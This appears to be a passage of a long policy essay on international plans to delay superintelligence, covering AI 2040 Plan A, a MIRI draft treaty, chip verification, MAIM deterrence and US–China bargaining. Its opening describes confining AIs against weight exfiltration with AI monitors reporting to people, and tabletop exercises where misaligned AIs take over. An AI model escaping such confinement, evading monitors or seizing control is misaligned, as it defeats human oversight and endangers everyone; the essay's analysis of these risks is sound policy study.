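At first, safety would depend on confining the AIs, whatever their goals. Astral Codex Ten describes data centres with connections so slow that an AI would need decades to copy its weights out. Guards would search visitors for USB drives. AIs from other companies and countries would watch everything and report suspicious behaviour to people. Testers would keep trying to break the defences. If an AI escaped, people would be prepared to bargain with it before treating it as an enemy.

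Researchers would then use the confined AIs to produce more honest ones, and put huge numbers of them to work on alignment. They would hope to replace today's systems with AI whose behaviour they could understand or even prove things about. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that three months would be nowhere near enough, and that ten years would probably not be enough for human researchers alone. He finds it plausible that a few years would be enough with a billion honest AIs thinking at a hundred times human speed. Even if governments adopted Plan A, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%.

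Much depends on when people start to trust the AIs' work. The project's alignment roadmap proposes handing safety work over to AI at a threshold called Min-H. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* says an AI at this level could at least automate AI research and the accompanying technical safety work, but calls the reason for stopping there "pretty fuzzy". The roadmap was written for a plan with much less time than Plan A, so researchers under Plan A could check the AIs for longer before relying on them.

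Extra time may not help if AIs learn to improve AI before they learn to make it safe. Test scores can show whether a training method is better, but it is hard to score an argument about what a more intelligent mind would want. According to the distillation, if AIs are comparatively bad at such arguments, they may already speed up AI research enormously by the time they can do the safety work. There might then be no level of capability at which AI is both useful for alignment and easy to control.

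The AIs would also need good judgement about values, because in the scenario they help decide humanity's long-term future. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one author accepted that such philosophical competence may be very hard to produce and may not come with intelligence, but hoped that years of access to roughly human-level AIs would let many people work on it.

### Could AI stay at expert level for years?

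Plan A estimates that without intervention, only two months would pass between top-expert AI and superintelligence. Under the plan, this step takes about five years, thirty times as long. A sceptic can object that nobody could hold AI near expert level for so much of the fourteen years between the plan's publication and 2040, and that superintelligence would arrive much sooner.

One possible reply is that the two-month figure assumes AIs doing AI research at full speed, which the deal forbids. The models that companies sell would be deliberately bad at AI research, and training records would show whether anyone was breaking the rule. But the AIs working on alignment would also have the skills to make AI more capable. Inspectors would have to distinguish alignment work from capabilities work, which can be hard. Training models on human judgements, for example, was both safety research and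 a commercial breakthrough.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubts that regulators could slow the improvement of algorithms by more than a factor of two. In the commenter's example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new set of training data. Academics notice that its model seems cleverer, though the standard tests don't show it. The American regulator has 200 staff, some of whom joined because of environmental concerns. By the time it raises the matter with India, several rivals have copied the method. A month later, a study suggests that the new models may be more inclined to scheme, and the president has to decide whether that is worth a confrontation. If the commenter is right about the factor of two, regulating methods would stretch two months to four, and the ban on automated research would have to provide nearly all of the remaining delay.

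Publishing AI research could also make the delay harder to maintain. Another commenter argues that AI has advanced mainly because researchers shared their discoveries freely, as Google's engineers did with the transformer, and fears that someone will publish a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. The commenter would let only vetted researchers see advanced work, and cites American restrictions on military radar as proof that governments can keep technical knowledge from spreading.

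Secrecy also has dangers. A third participant points out that if only the US and Chinese governments knew the efficient method, each could run it without the other's knowledge. The deal would then last only while both governments were too afraid of their own AI to use it. One author adds that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether a company's AI is safe.

The authors also expect publication to discourage research, since a company gains less from a discovery that it has to share. But many researchers like to publish, and a company can profit from being first even if others soon copy it. According to a comment on the announcement, the co-author Romeo Dean found the point about researchers compelling when a podcast host raised it, and said that regulation would have to be the main way to slow algorithmic progress. A staged rule might reduce the danger by letting inspectors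 from both countries see a new method immediately, and the public see it once the inspectors had agreed that it would not make powerful AI much cheaper to train. The public would then be less able to check the companies and the inspectors.

### Who decides when to go further?

*Total research transparency would be nice* treats publication as the main way governments would arrive at rules. Everyone would see the research, someone would object to a method, and governments would negotiate over whether to ban it.

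The critic of the AI Futures Project objects that this gives them no procedure for deciding. In 2031 in the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way to make AI learn on the job. The method would be worth a lot of money, but a model that used it could gain new abilities after its release, and safety checks only examine models before release. Chinese regulators think the method is fine, while American regulators want to ban it. The US president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and yell at each other, and Xi finally agrees to a ban in both countries. The critic asks whether the plan is "to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis", and thinks agreements exist to replace this kind of contest with rules.

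Kokotajlo replied that the team had debated how much structure to propose and would gladly accept a better design. He argued that even without one, research transparency and case-by-case bargaining would be a significant improvement on the present. The critic answered that governments would hesitate to sign a deal that put their economies at a rival's mercy but did not say how to settle disputes.

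Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he pictures something like the cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, with hundreds of officials in constant contact. That alliance survived serious disagreements. Stalin began asking for a second front in Europe in 1941, and the Normandy landings came only in June 1944. But a dispute over a training method would have to be settled in less than three years if the company went on using the method in the meantime.

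The deal therefore most needs a rule for what happens while the governments disagree about a method. In the story, a method stays legal until they agree to ban it. Under MIRI's draft, training limits stay in place until both governments agree to relax them. Plan A could likewise prohibit new methods until both governments approve them, without deciding in advance who should win a dispute. But each government could then veto the other's research, and the one that was behind might use its veto to hold its rival back.

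### Why not race, sabotage rivals or shut everything down?

The authors compare Plan A with four other courses that an American president might choose around 2029:

- Plan D is to race. Companies automate AI research as fast as they can, and the government puts AI in charge of weapons and factories to beat China.
- Plan C is to spend the American lead on safety. Regulators can slow companies down, but only by a few months, because China would otherwise overtake them.
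- Plan B is the same as Plan C, except that the United States also sabotages Chinese AI projects to gain time.
- Plan S is to shut it all down. In the authors' version, people can go on using existing AIs but nobody may create new ones.

Kokotajlo objects that Plans B, C and D all continue the race, and he thinks alignment will probably take more than a year. In the authors' short stories about these plans, negotiations with China fail because the United States will not let China check American compliance. Timewell reports that the authors consider Plan D the most likely course, at 25 to 50%, and give Plan A 3 to 15%. 80,000 Hours gives Plan A 5 to 20%. Lawfare says Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate, which may explain the difference.

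The team has also run about 100 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AIs. Most began shortly before the automation of AI research and ended with AIs that could easily take over if they were misaligned. In about ten, the players started from an informal agreement on something like Plan A, and those went much better on average. This is weak evidence for the plan, because those players began with one of its hardest steps already done. Some of these games still ended badly. In one, governments restricted computing power without seeing how companies used it, and alignment research made little progress. A new administration then removed the limits, and misaligned AIs took over.

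*AI 2040 Plan A* takes Plan S seriously, and one of its authors wrote that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". But it raises a similar concern about Plan S. In a passage quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, it says that even a well-run shutdown would "plausibly collapse within a decade or so into another dangerous race". Alexander's examples are the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years, and the START treaties between Washington and Moscow, which held for a few decades before the last one expired in 2026. Hidden projects are also a greater danger in a shutdown, because under Plan A the open projects could move just fast enough to stay ahead of them.

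These precedents don't clearly favour Plan A. An agreement as durable as START would last long enough for a shutdown of several decades, while one as fragile as the Iran deal would end Plan A before it reached expert-level AI. If a shutdown collapsed in 2036, the race would resume with the AI of 2029, but if Plan A collapsed that year, it would resume with AI that could reach superintelligence in two months at full speed. Plan A is the better choice only if researchers learn enough about alignment by then to make up for this added risk. The authors accept most of that reasoning. They say people should prefer Plan S if they expect the deal to last and think that stronger AI would add more danger than help, and Plan A if they expect the reverse.

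A shutdown could also be made harder to reverse. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement suggested destroying the most advanced chip factories and the machines that equip them, so that a new race could not begin in earnest for 10 to 20 years. An author replied that this was plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but worried that 100,000 hidden chips would be worth much more in a world with few others. The commenter thought spies would probably discover a secret project using those chips, and that most of the chips would fail after about five years.

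The two sides also disagree about how people would use a longer delay. Another commenter would use it to raise human intelligence, so that cleverer people could solve alignment. One of the authors thinks that a large increase across the whole population would take at least 40 years, and that some of the cleverer people might build superintelligence faster. Waiting that long has little point for someone who thinks AI can do the alignment research, though there may be no quicker way if it can't.

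Soares takes the second view. In remarks that thezvi quotes, he calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but doubts that it would work as written. He expects people working with AIs on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He thinks an honest investigation would probably show that they should stop pursuing superintelligence with anything like modern methods, but that they would be unlikely to heed this finding. He does not regard this problem as completely fatal, because the attempt might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S.

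One of the tabletop exercises went much as Soares fears. AIs at several companies warned that they probably could not align their successors and recommended a pause, but the human chief executives told them to go faster because their competitors would. Plan A would remove much of that pressure, since both countries could keep their AIs at expert level and still have growing economies. It offers less protection if the AIs give a wrong answer that everyone believes, because nobody would see a reason to stop.

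## What would stop a country from cheating, and what if the agreement collapsed?

Under both MIRI's draft agreement and Plan A, the United States and China would each assume that the other was trying to cheat, and would want evidence that those attempts were failing. Such evidence is harder to get for AI than for missiles, because a finished model is a computer file that someone can copy onto a few drives. Inspectors would therefore monitor the chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes computing power as one of the most promising things to check, because advanced AI requires it. Governments could control where the hardware goes, change its design so that others can monitor its use, or both.

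### Finding the chips that already exist

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold computing power equal to about 20 million H100 chips, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million, so inspectors who visited only those three companies would miss most of this computing power.

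Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each country would have 120 days to move every cluster above the sixteen-chip limit into a declared facility and to send the technical body a list of the chips, with serial numbers where they exist. Officials would compare owners' reports with sales records and interview the technicians who build data centres. A country would have to give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

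Large clusters are easy to find because of their buildings and electricity use. A hundred thousand H100s, with cooling, draw roughly as much power as 100,000 American homes, while sixteen draw about as much as 18 homes. The table shows the drafters' judgements about detection and the time a cluster would need for an illegal run of 10²⁴ FLOP if its chips worked at half their top speed.

| H100s in a hidden cluster | Can others find it? | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
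|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Yes, easily | About 6 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably | About 2 days |
| 1,000 | Unclear | About 3 weeks |
| 100 | With great difficulty | About 8 months |

Someone with a few hundred chips could break the training limit and have a fair chance of going unnoticed. This is less alarming because the resulting model would be comparable to ones that people could still use legally. A run a thousand times larger, on 1,000 chips, would take more than sixty years. The limit works by leaving a wide margin between what someone can hide and what would be dangerous, which matters more than catching every small violation.

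Plan A's estimate that inspectors would find 98.5% of chips looks optimistic given the record of American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in China. The gap between the low and high figures is about 6.5% of the chips sold worldwide, more than four times the share that Plan A expects inspectors to miss. But Epoch AI had to work from indictments and press investigations, whereas inspectors under an agreement could enter buildings and demand records. China would also be helping to search for chips on its own soil, though it might be hiding some as well.

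Plan A's calculations assume that it is. The hidden Chinese project in the scenario has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. Having so few chips keeps the project slow only if it cannot copy the discoveries of the much larger legal projects.

### Following new chips from the factory

New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies can make them. Astral Codex Ten names Nvidia and Huawei among the designers, and TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China among the manufacturers. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring each stage of production, from processors and memory to final assembly, and tracking every chip until it is installed in a declared data centre. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

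Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but it could hardly sign a treaty as a state alongside China. The drafters point out that Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty either, yet international inspectors visit its nuclear plants under an arrangement that includes the United States.

AI chip production is growing so fast that each year of delay adds a great deal to the count. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Broadcom shipped TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. That is a tenth of everything the industry had sold by the end of 2025. Scher and colleagues argue that old chips will still be worth finding as their share of the total shrinks, because a hidden project needs a certain number of chips however many others exist.

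### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors who have found a data centre still have to determine whether it is answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. One method being developed repeats some of the data centre's work. A company gives inspectors a sealed copy of the model it claims to be running, and monitoring equipment records what enters and leaves the data centre. Inspectors then choose some answers at random, put the same questions to the sealed copy on computers they trust, and check whether the results match. The inputs for a million words or so of output take only a couple of megabytes. A large training run would need perhaps a million times more data or computation than such an allowance would permit.

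Engineers have two problems to solve before governments can rely on this. Chips don't always do their arithmetic in the same order, so two honest runs of one model can give slightly different answers, and a cheat might hide forbidden work within the differences that inspectors allow. Companies also don't want a rival country's inspectors to read their customers' conversations or copy their models.

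Measuring only totals would be simpler but reveal less. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that neither the total FLOP used to train a model nor the split between training and use is enough to expose a determined cheat. For example, a company could report the right total and still have used a prohibited training method. A related working paper, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, sketches a system for checking more than totals while protecting users' privacy. The work is at an early stage, and its author wants critics to attack the design on paper before anyone tries to break it in a laboratory.

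Chips could eventually do some of the monitoring. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes features that could report how much computation, which data and which techniques a company used, without revealing the model's weights. Other features could verify how the chips in a cluster are connected, since training a leading model requires very fast links between them.

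| Method | What it can show | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites, power records and spying | Where large data centres are | In use |
| Sales records and factory audits | Where new chips go | Partly in use for export controls, but not jointly |
| Inspectors inside data centres | Which chips are there, and whether they are switched on | Possible now, if governments agree |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and forbidden research | Possible now |
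| Monitoring devices attached to chips | Whether the chips do the work their owner declared | In development |
| Security features inside chips | The same, from a distance, with a possible off-switch | Mostly research |

The estimates for the last two rows vary. Plan A's equipment would take one or two years to get ready, according to Astral Codex Ten. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that on-chip features that could resist a capable state would take two to five years, with weaker versions available in months. They saw little progress in the year after that estimate appeared, so they would start by placing people in the data centres.

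Some uses of AI may never be open to inspection. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons. No army wants a rival to examine the software in its drones. An agreement about large data centres avoids most of this difficulty, unless governments also insist on exempting military ones.

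### Inspections, interviews and whistleblowers

If China suspected that a warehouse in Nevada held undeclared chips, it could ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site the other side had not declared. Scher and colleagues take the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which such an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council votes to stop it. Their draft instead requires approval from the Executive Council, which acts only by consensus. Read literally, this would let the United States veto the inspection of its own warehouse. The drafters could fix this by following the convention's rule more closely, but no country has ever used the convention's procedure, perhaps because publicly accusing another government is politically risky and finding nothing is embarrassing.

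Governments could also gather evidence by interviewing the people who have the skills for forbidden research, since there are few enough of them to make this possible. Inspectors could examine the code that companies submit for legal training runs. If it contained a clever method that nobody had published, someone must have done forbidden research to find it.

The Soviet biological weapons programme is a discouraging precedent. The Soviet Union signed the convention banning such weapons in 1972, then ran a secret network that employed about 40,000 people. Western governments did not learn its true scale until scientists began to defect in 1989. The case shows that thousands of people can keep a secret for more than a decade, though not that inspections fail, since the convention had no inspectors. A hidden AI project might employ only a few hundred people, and fewer once AI systems could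 do most of the research, so there would be hardly anyone to defect.

### How fast do better algorithms erode a limit?

A limit measured in FLOP weakens as researchers learn to do more with each operation. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, it would take about 4.2 years to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP (log(100)/log(3)). Developers could then build, without permission, a model as capable as one that is illegal today.

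The last two columns below suppose, purely for illustration, that a dangerous system would take 10²⁸ FLOP with today's methods.

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | From 10²⁴ to 10²² | From 10²⁸ to 10²⁴ | From 10²⁸ to 10²² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 8.4 years | 12.6 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 5.1 years | 7.7 years |
| 10-fold | 2.0 years | 4.0 years | 6.0 years |

Scher and colleagues use a threefold yearly rate, the historical estimate for improvements in training methods. Some current estimates are sixfold or more, and including gains from techniques that developers apply after the main training brings the total to about tenfold. Under the illustrative assumption, fixed limits would therefore prevent unmonitored training from producing a dangerous system for about six to thirteen years. The limits would last the twenty years that ControlAI wants only if the computation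 needed fell by no more than half each year.

These figures assume research continues at its present pace, which the agreement is meant to prevent. Some improvements help only in very large training runs, so a small hidden project would gain less than the averages suggest. But developers can increasingly spread a training run over several sites, which weakens a rule that relies on finding one large run in one large building.

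Governments could keep lowering the thresholds only until the clusters became too small to find, perhaps at about a hundred chips. A halt lasting decades therefore depends on the MIRI draft's research restrictions at least as much as on its chip limits, and the research restrictions would be the hardest part of the draft for inspectors to check.

### Breakout time and the decision to keep the chips

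Instead of cheating in secret, a government could expel the inspectors and start training AI openly. Breakout time is how long it would then need to build what the agreement forbids. The other countries would have to act within that time.

Dividing the computation needed for a training run by the speed of the chips gives a rough minimum for how long the run would take. On the same assumption of 10²⁸ FLOP, a country with 1 million H100-equivalents would need about eight months, and a country with 10 million would need a little over three weeks. Experiments and failed attempts would add time, but better algorithms could save it, since two years of threefold annual progress would cut eight months to less than four weeks.

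Destroying the chips and the factories would greatly lengthen breakout time. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country starting from nothing might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure. They keep the chips anyway because people could go on using existing AI, and because governments are more likely to accept an agreement that spares such valuable property. They admit they may not have struck the best balance, but hope that good verification and a firm willingness to act would be enough. Gathering chips into known facilities at least makes them easier to disable.

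The draft would also let factories keep making AI chips as long as inspectors track them. The stock could therefore keep growing, and every new data centre would shorten the time other governments have to respond. If the agreement is meant to last for decades, the argument for keeping today's chips is a weaker argument for making many more.

The response would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, members could disrupt the project by other means, a vague phrase that could include many kinds of action. Sanctions usually take months or years to hurt, so only something like sabotage would be quick enough to stop a country three weeks from success.

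### Sabotage as a deterrent

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed making that threat the basis of security. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Each state would expect this, so none would try. They believe the great powers are already in this position, because AI projects are easy to damage.

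States would first spy on one another's projects. They could then secretly degrade a training run, so that the model came out worse for no obvious reason. They could escalate to open cyberattacks, interference with chip supplies and sabotage of equipment, and finally to missile strikes on data centres or the power plants that supply them. Under the proposal, states would announce these steps in advance, so that a rival could tell a limited warning from the start of a war. A more formal version would add jointly controlled off-switches.

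MAIM has one advantage over a treaty, which is that it only requires leaders to fear that a rival might possess a superintelligence. They don't have to believe that it would escape human control. MAIM could therefore still operate after an agreement had collapsed, or if nobody ever signed one.

Critics doubt that MAIM would be stable. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI companies already use AI in their research, so it would be hard to tell when ordinary progress had become a bid for dominance. A government that waits for proof may act too late, but if it acts on suspicion, it may bomb a data centre that was doing nothing unusual, in a country with nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence promises retaliation after an attack, which gives both sides a reason to wait, whereas MAIM works only if a state strikes before its rival has finished. The threat of a strike also encourages states to bury,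 scatter or hide their data centres, which leaves their rivals less informed and more afraid.

Sabotage also delays a country's AI development without settling what happens next. A corrupted training run sets the victim back a few weeks or months. Destroyed data centres may take a year or two to replace, and the engineers keep their knowledge. Announcing the escalation ladder would reduce the danger of misunderstanding, but it wouldn't make the bid easier to detect.

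Multi-sovereign deterrence is a more recent proposal that tries to solve both problems by adding an international organisation. It would gather most of the world's advanced computing power into a few secure sites, where its members could see what was happening. The organisation could stop a dangerous project. Individual member states could also do so, through shared off-switches and, in extreme cases, by intervening alone. France, Britain and the European Union might start the coalition without waiting for the superpowers.

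Giving many states an off-switch makes it harder for one government to capture the system, but it also makes a mistaken shutdown more likely. If each of twenty members independently had a 2% chance per year of stopping the machines without good reason, the chance that at least one did so would be about 33% a year. Requiring several members to agree would reduce false alarms but would let a few allies protect one another.

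### Mutually assured compute destruction

Under Plan A, as Tom Davidson describes it in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the United States and China would agree beforehand to make their new data centres easy for each other to destroy. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would put its own in Canada. American chips would keep working only while they received encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips would need messages from the United States. A government that detected cheating would stop sending the messages and destroy the other's data centres.

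According to a summary by 80,000 Hours, the aim is to make progress reversible. Each country would store its older chips out of the other's reach. The United States would hold about 80% of these chips and China 8%, roughly their shares before the deal. Neither side could then gain by waiting for the data centres to fill up, then leaving the deal and taking them.

Plan A is more stable than MAIM in one respect, because both sides agree to keep their data centres vulnerable and neither has to find a buried one or fly bombers across an ocean. But an attacker would have to destroy far more, since factories and robots could quickly replace the lost data centres. Plan A therefore confines the factories and robots to special zones that the rival can also attack, and Davidson calculates that carrying out the threat in the late 2030s would mean destroying most of the physical economy.

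### The "dry tinder" objection

Davidson supports the basic logic of Plan A, but compares its growing stock of chips to wooden towers that a city builds while a fire burns outside the gates. The towers may help people study and guide the fire, but if it gets in, they will make the city burn much faster.

He works from the AI Futures Project's own numbers. While the deal holds back improvements in software, the world's computing power grows about fivefold a year from 2030. It is about 100 times larger by 2033 and grows by another factor of about 100 by 2040. The project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. After two tenfold increases, an explosion in 2033 would be about 25 times faster than one in 2030. After four, in 2040, it would be about 625 times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would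 take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

Unused software advances would add to the danger if the agreement collapsed. A country that abandoned it could immediately use years of published but forbidden discoveries. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to start an intelligence explosion. Each would have a reason to act first, because it would know that a rival might be days from superintelligence.

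Davidson's figure for the speed in 2040 is probably too high. Some research has to wait for experiments to finish, however many chips are available. The figure also assumes that the rule of five holds across a ten-thousandfold increase, far beyond anything observed. But the objection would still apply if the true figure were a tenth of Davidson's. A year would shrink to about six days, and governments rarely do anything important that quickly.

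Davidson raised this problem with the AI Futures Project when he read a draft. The group's main answer is that mutual destruction would remove the new chips before anyone could use them for an intelligence explosion. It also gives two reasons for preferring more chips to cleverer algorithms. A large model of a familiar kind can reason in ordinary words, while a more efficient one might reason in "neuralese", strings of numbers that people can't understand. Algorithms are also harder to contain than chips, because a hidden project can copy an idea from a published paper but not a data centre.

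That answer depends on the threat of destruction, and Forethought gives three reasons to doubt that threat. Detecting a violation might take days, by which time the intelligence explosion could be over or the cheating country could have copied its best models elsewhere. Destroying the data centres might also take days if the country had disabled the off-switches and sent troops to defend the sites. Davidson worries most about the third reason, that a government might decide not to carry out the threat.

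If China caught the United States cheating in 2040 and destroyed its data centres, the United States would destroy China's. Plan A projects that China will have a little over half as much computing power as the United States that year, but after the destruction it would have a tenth as much. Attacking would therefore wreck China's own economy and worsen its position in the race that followed. China would do it only if its leaders were convinced that the American project might kill everyone. The fear of retaliation that discourages a nuclear first strike would here discourage the punishment on which the deal depends.

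The threat is more believable when the United States makes it against China. By the same figures, destruction would raise the American advantage over China from less than twofold to tenfold, so an American president would have a strategic reason to punish Chinese cheating, and perhaps to look for an excuse to do so.

Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. This would make the threat credible, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy within hours, and people would have to trust AIs with that decision years before the handover that Plan A schedules for 2040. He also suggests reversing the plan by banning new chips and chip factories and letting software improve slowly. A country that broke the deal would then have fewer chips to use. If software turned out to be too dangerous, governments could still decide to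 build more chips, whereas a government that began with chips would later have to persuade people to demolish them.

Davidson says that someone who thinks an uncontrolled race is almost certain to end in extinction loses little by making it faster, and so may accept Plan A despite the risk that its collapse would speed up the race. For someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10%, partly because a shortage of chips might prevent an explosion, a failed Plan A could be considerably worse than no plan. Davidson isn't sure which route is safer, but he leans towards starting with software.

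His objection also applies, in a weaker form, to the MIRI draft. That agreement would hold AI at a lower level and restrict research that would build up a stock of banned methods, so countries would be further from superintelligence if it collapsed. But factories could keep producing chips throughout a halt that might last decades, and the agreement does not require anyone to put the new data centres within a rival's reach.

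## Would the United States, China and other governments agree?

Inspectors and deterrents matter only after governments have signed an agreement, and no agreement could work without the United States and China. Both might fear superintelligence and still refuse to sign. Their decision depends heavily on whether they expect superintelligence to destroy the country that builds it or to make that country dominant.

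### How beliefs change the bargain

Suppose each government can either build superintelligence or refrain. In each pair of scores below, the American score comes first. Extinction scores 0 and the best result scores 4.

In the first table, both governments believe that superintelligence would kill its builder along with everyone else.

| | China refrains | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| United States refrains | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
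| United States builds | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Neither government can gain by building advanced AI. If both refrain, each has reason to keep refraining even without inspectors, because it would lose everything by starting to build. If both were already building, neither could save itself by stopping alone, but it is hard to see why either would have started.

In the second table, both governments believe that whoever builds superintelligence would control it and gain a decisive advantage. A government that builds alone scores 4 and its rival scores 1. If both race, each scores 2.

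| | China refrains | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| United States refrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States builds | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each government scores higher by building now, whatever the other does: 4 rather than 3 if the other refrains, and 2 rather than 1 if the other builds. Both therefore build and score 2, although both would have scored 3 by refraining. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement can still hold if cheating is risky enough. Suppose that if inspectors catch a cheating government in time, the result is an ordinary race, in which it scores 2. Cheating then has a lower expected score than complying if the chance of being caught is more than one half.

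Most leaders probably believe something in between. Let *q* be the probability that superintelligence kills everyone, whoever builds it, and suppose that otherwise the second table applies. If the rival refrains, a government that builds can expect 4(1 − *q*), which is less than the 3 it would get by refraining once *q* exceeds 25%. If the rival builds, building gives 2(1 − *q*) and refraining gives only 1 − *q*, so building is better at any *q* below 100%. Between 25% and 100%, mutual restraint and racing are therefore both stable, because each government will do what it expects the other to do.

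The 25% threshold comes from invented scores. A leader who thinks extinction far worse than defeat might score it at −20, which would lower the threshold to about 4%. Campaigners therefore have to convince a government that the danger outweighs the prize, but not that everyone will certainly die. The government then needs some assurance about its rival. Campaigners also have to convince both governments. If only the American government believed the first table, its restraint would not protect it, because China would still expect to gain by building.

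Supporters of a ban mostly argue from the first table. In an essay for Persuasion in June 2026, Miotti wrote that no country has an interest in anyone, including itself, building superintelligence. Donald Trump sounds much closer to the second table. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes him telling Asian and Pacific leaders on 19 November that the United States was proud to be "the world leader in superintelligence" and that the technology was "almost completely good". His administration uses "superintelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general, so he was not necessarily praising machines that outdo humans at everything, but he was describing a lead that he wants to keep.

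### What would each side have to give up?

The second table at least contains an outcome that both governments prefer to a race. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that this shared interest is not enough for a deal, because the two governments would also have to agree on who ends up ahead. Under Plan A, Chinese companies would get access to American methods and time to catch up, which makes the plan attractive to Beijing and hard for Washington to accept. If the terms instead preserved the American lead, Chinese leaders would see them as a way of holding China down.

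This objection is strongest if leaders care only about relative power. Any Chinese gain would then be an American loss, so no terms could satisfy both. If they also fear extinction, a deal that reduces that risk benefits both countries, and each can concede a little in return. For example, American presidents accepted rough equality in nuclear missiles in the 1970s. But the Soviet Union had by then caught up without American help, whereas Plan A would have the United States help its rival catch up.

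An American president could not carry out the American side of an agreement alone, either. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls legislation and spending, and the courts would hear the companies' claims. A formal treaty also needs the Senate's consent, which 34 of its 100 members can block. Friedman thinks Plan A credits each country with the other's strengths, by assuming that Washington could command industry as Beijing does and that Beijing would open its records to auditors as an American company might.

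He also doubts the timetable. He says the AI Futures Project itself judges that essential work on verification has not started or is behind schedule, yet the scenario goes from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. He notes that the project also estimates a roughly 48% chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

Other countries would bargain too. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands each control part of the chip supply and could ask for security guarantees or exemptions in return for their help. Plan A would put the rivals' data centres in Canada and Mongolia, which might object to hosting targets for attack.

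Friedman would begin with small steps that either side could reverse. The two governments could notify each other of certain activities, allow visits to declared civilian data centres, agree on tests for the most dangerous abilities and keep a crisis hotline. Washington could relax some export controls in return. Several of these steps resemble the early stages of MIRI's proposed agreement, so part of the disagreement is about how much time there is. Small steps could build the institutions for larger ones if superintelligence is twenty years away, but they may produce little beyond the hotline if it is only three years away.

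### Could China enforce the rules at home?

China might also sign an agreement and then fail to carry it out. A participant in Apart Research's 2025 sprint examined how *A Narrow Path* would fit Chinese politics. The proposal calls for regulators with some independence from politicians, but Chinese regulators answer to the Party and come under pressure from local governments and favoured companies. The participant suggests requiring regulators to be competent and open to checks instead. China's nuclear regulators are part of Party-led ministries, yet inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency work alongside them.

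Local officials are another weak point, because they earn credit for growth and investment and may protect an AI company that brings both. During the national campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong provinces under-reported emissions and disabled monitors. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams. The participant would have central and international inspectors check AI companies in the same way. A treaty organisation could present some of this inspection as technical help, since people who deliver equipment and training also see what happens on site.

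Companies might cheat without help from officials, for instance by training several models, each below the compute threshold, and merging them into a stronger one. The suggested remedies are better records from the chips and a role for the Party committees already inside technology companies. The committees would help only as long as the Party wanted companies to obey the rules.

That last condition is the hardest to secure. China has a reason to stay in an agreement while it depends on foreign chips, but that reason weakens as its own chip factories improve. The participant therefore wants the agreement to offer rewards from the start, including access to chips and markets, senior positions in international projects such as GUARD, and a share of the wealth from safe AI. It would also impose sanctions on countries that leave.

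The pollution campaign suggests that Beijing can overrule local officials when it wants to, so I would worry less about the provinces than about the national government's reasons for staying in the agreement.

American enforcement is not secure either, because a new president can reverse a predecessor's policy. The participant thinks the United States and its leading AI companies may now be the bigger obstacle. Washington's chip policy also makes agreement harder. HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* reports that a new American rule further restricted China's access to advanced chips on the day Trump and Xi Jinping met in November. Such rules give Washington leverage now, but they also add to Beijing's reasons to build its own chip factories, which would end that leverage.

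### Would political will follow understanding?

MIRI argues that leaders would act if they understood the danger. Writing for ControlAI, Miotti makes a similar claim in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. He points out that more than 70 British parliamentarians called for a ban within three days of the warning Jacob Coxon gave when he left Anthropic. This is fair evidence that a frightening warning can move legislators quickly. But the parliamentarians were asking the government to act, and it has declined to support the ban.

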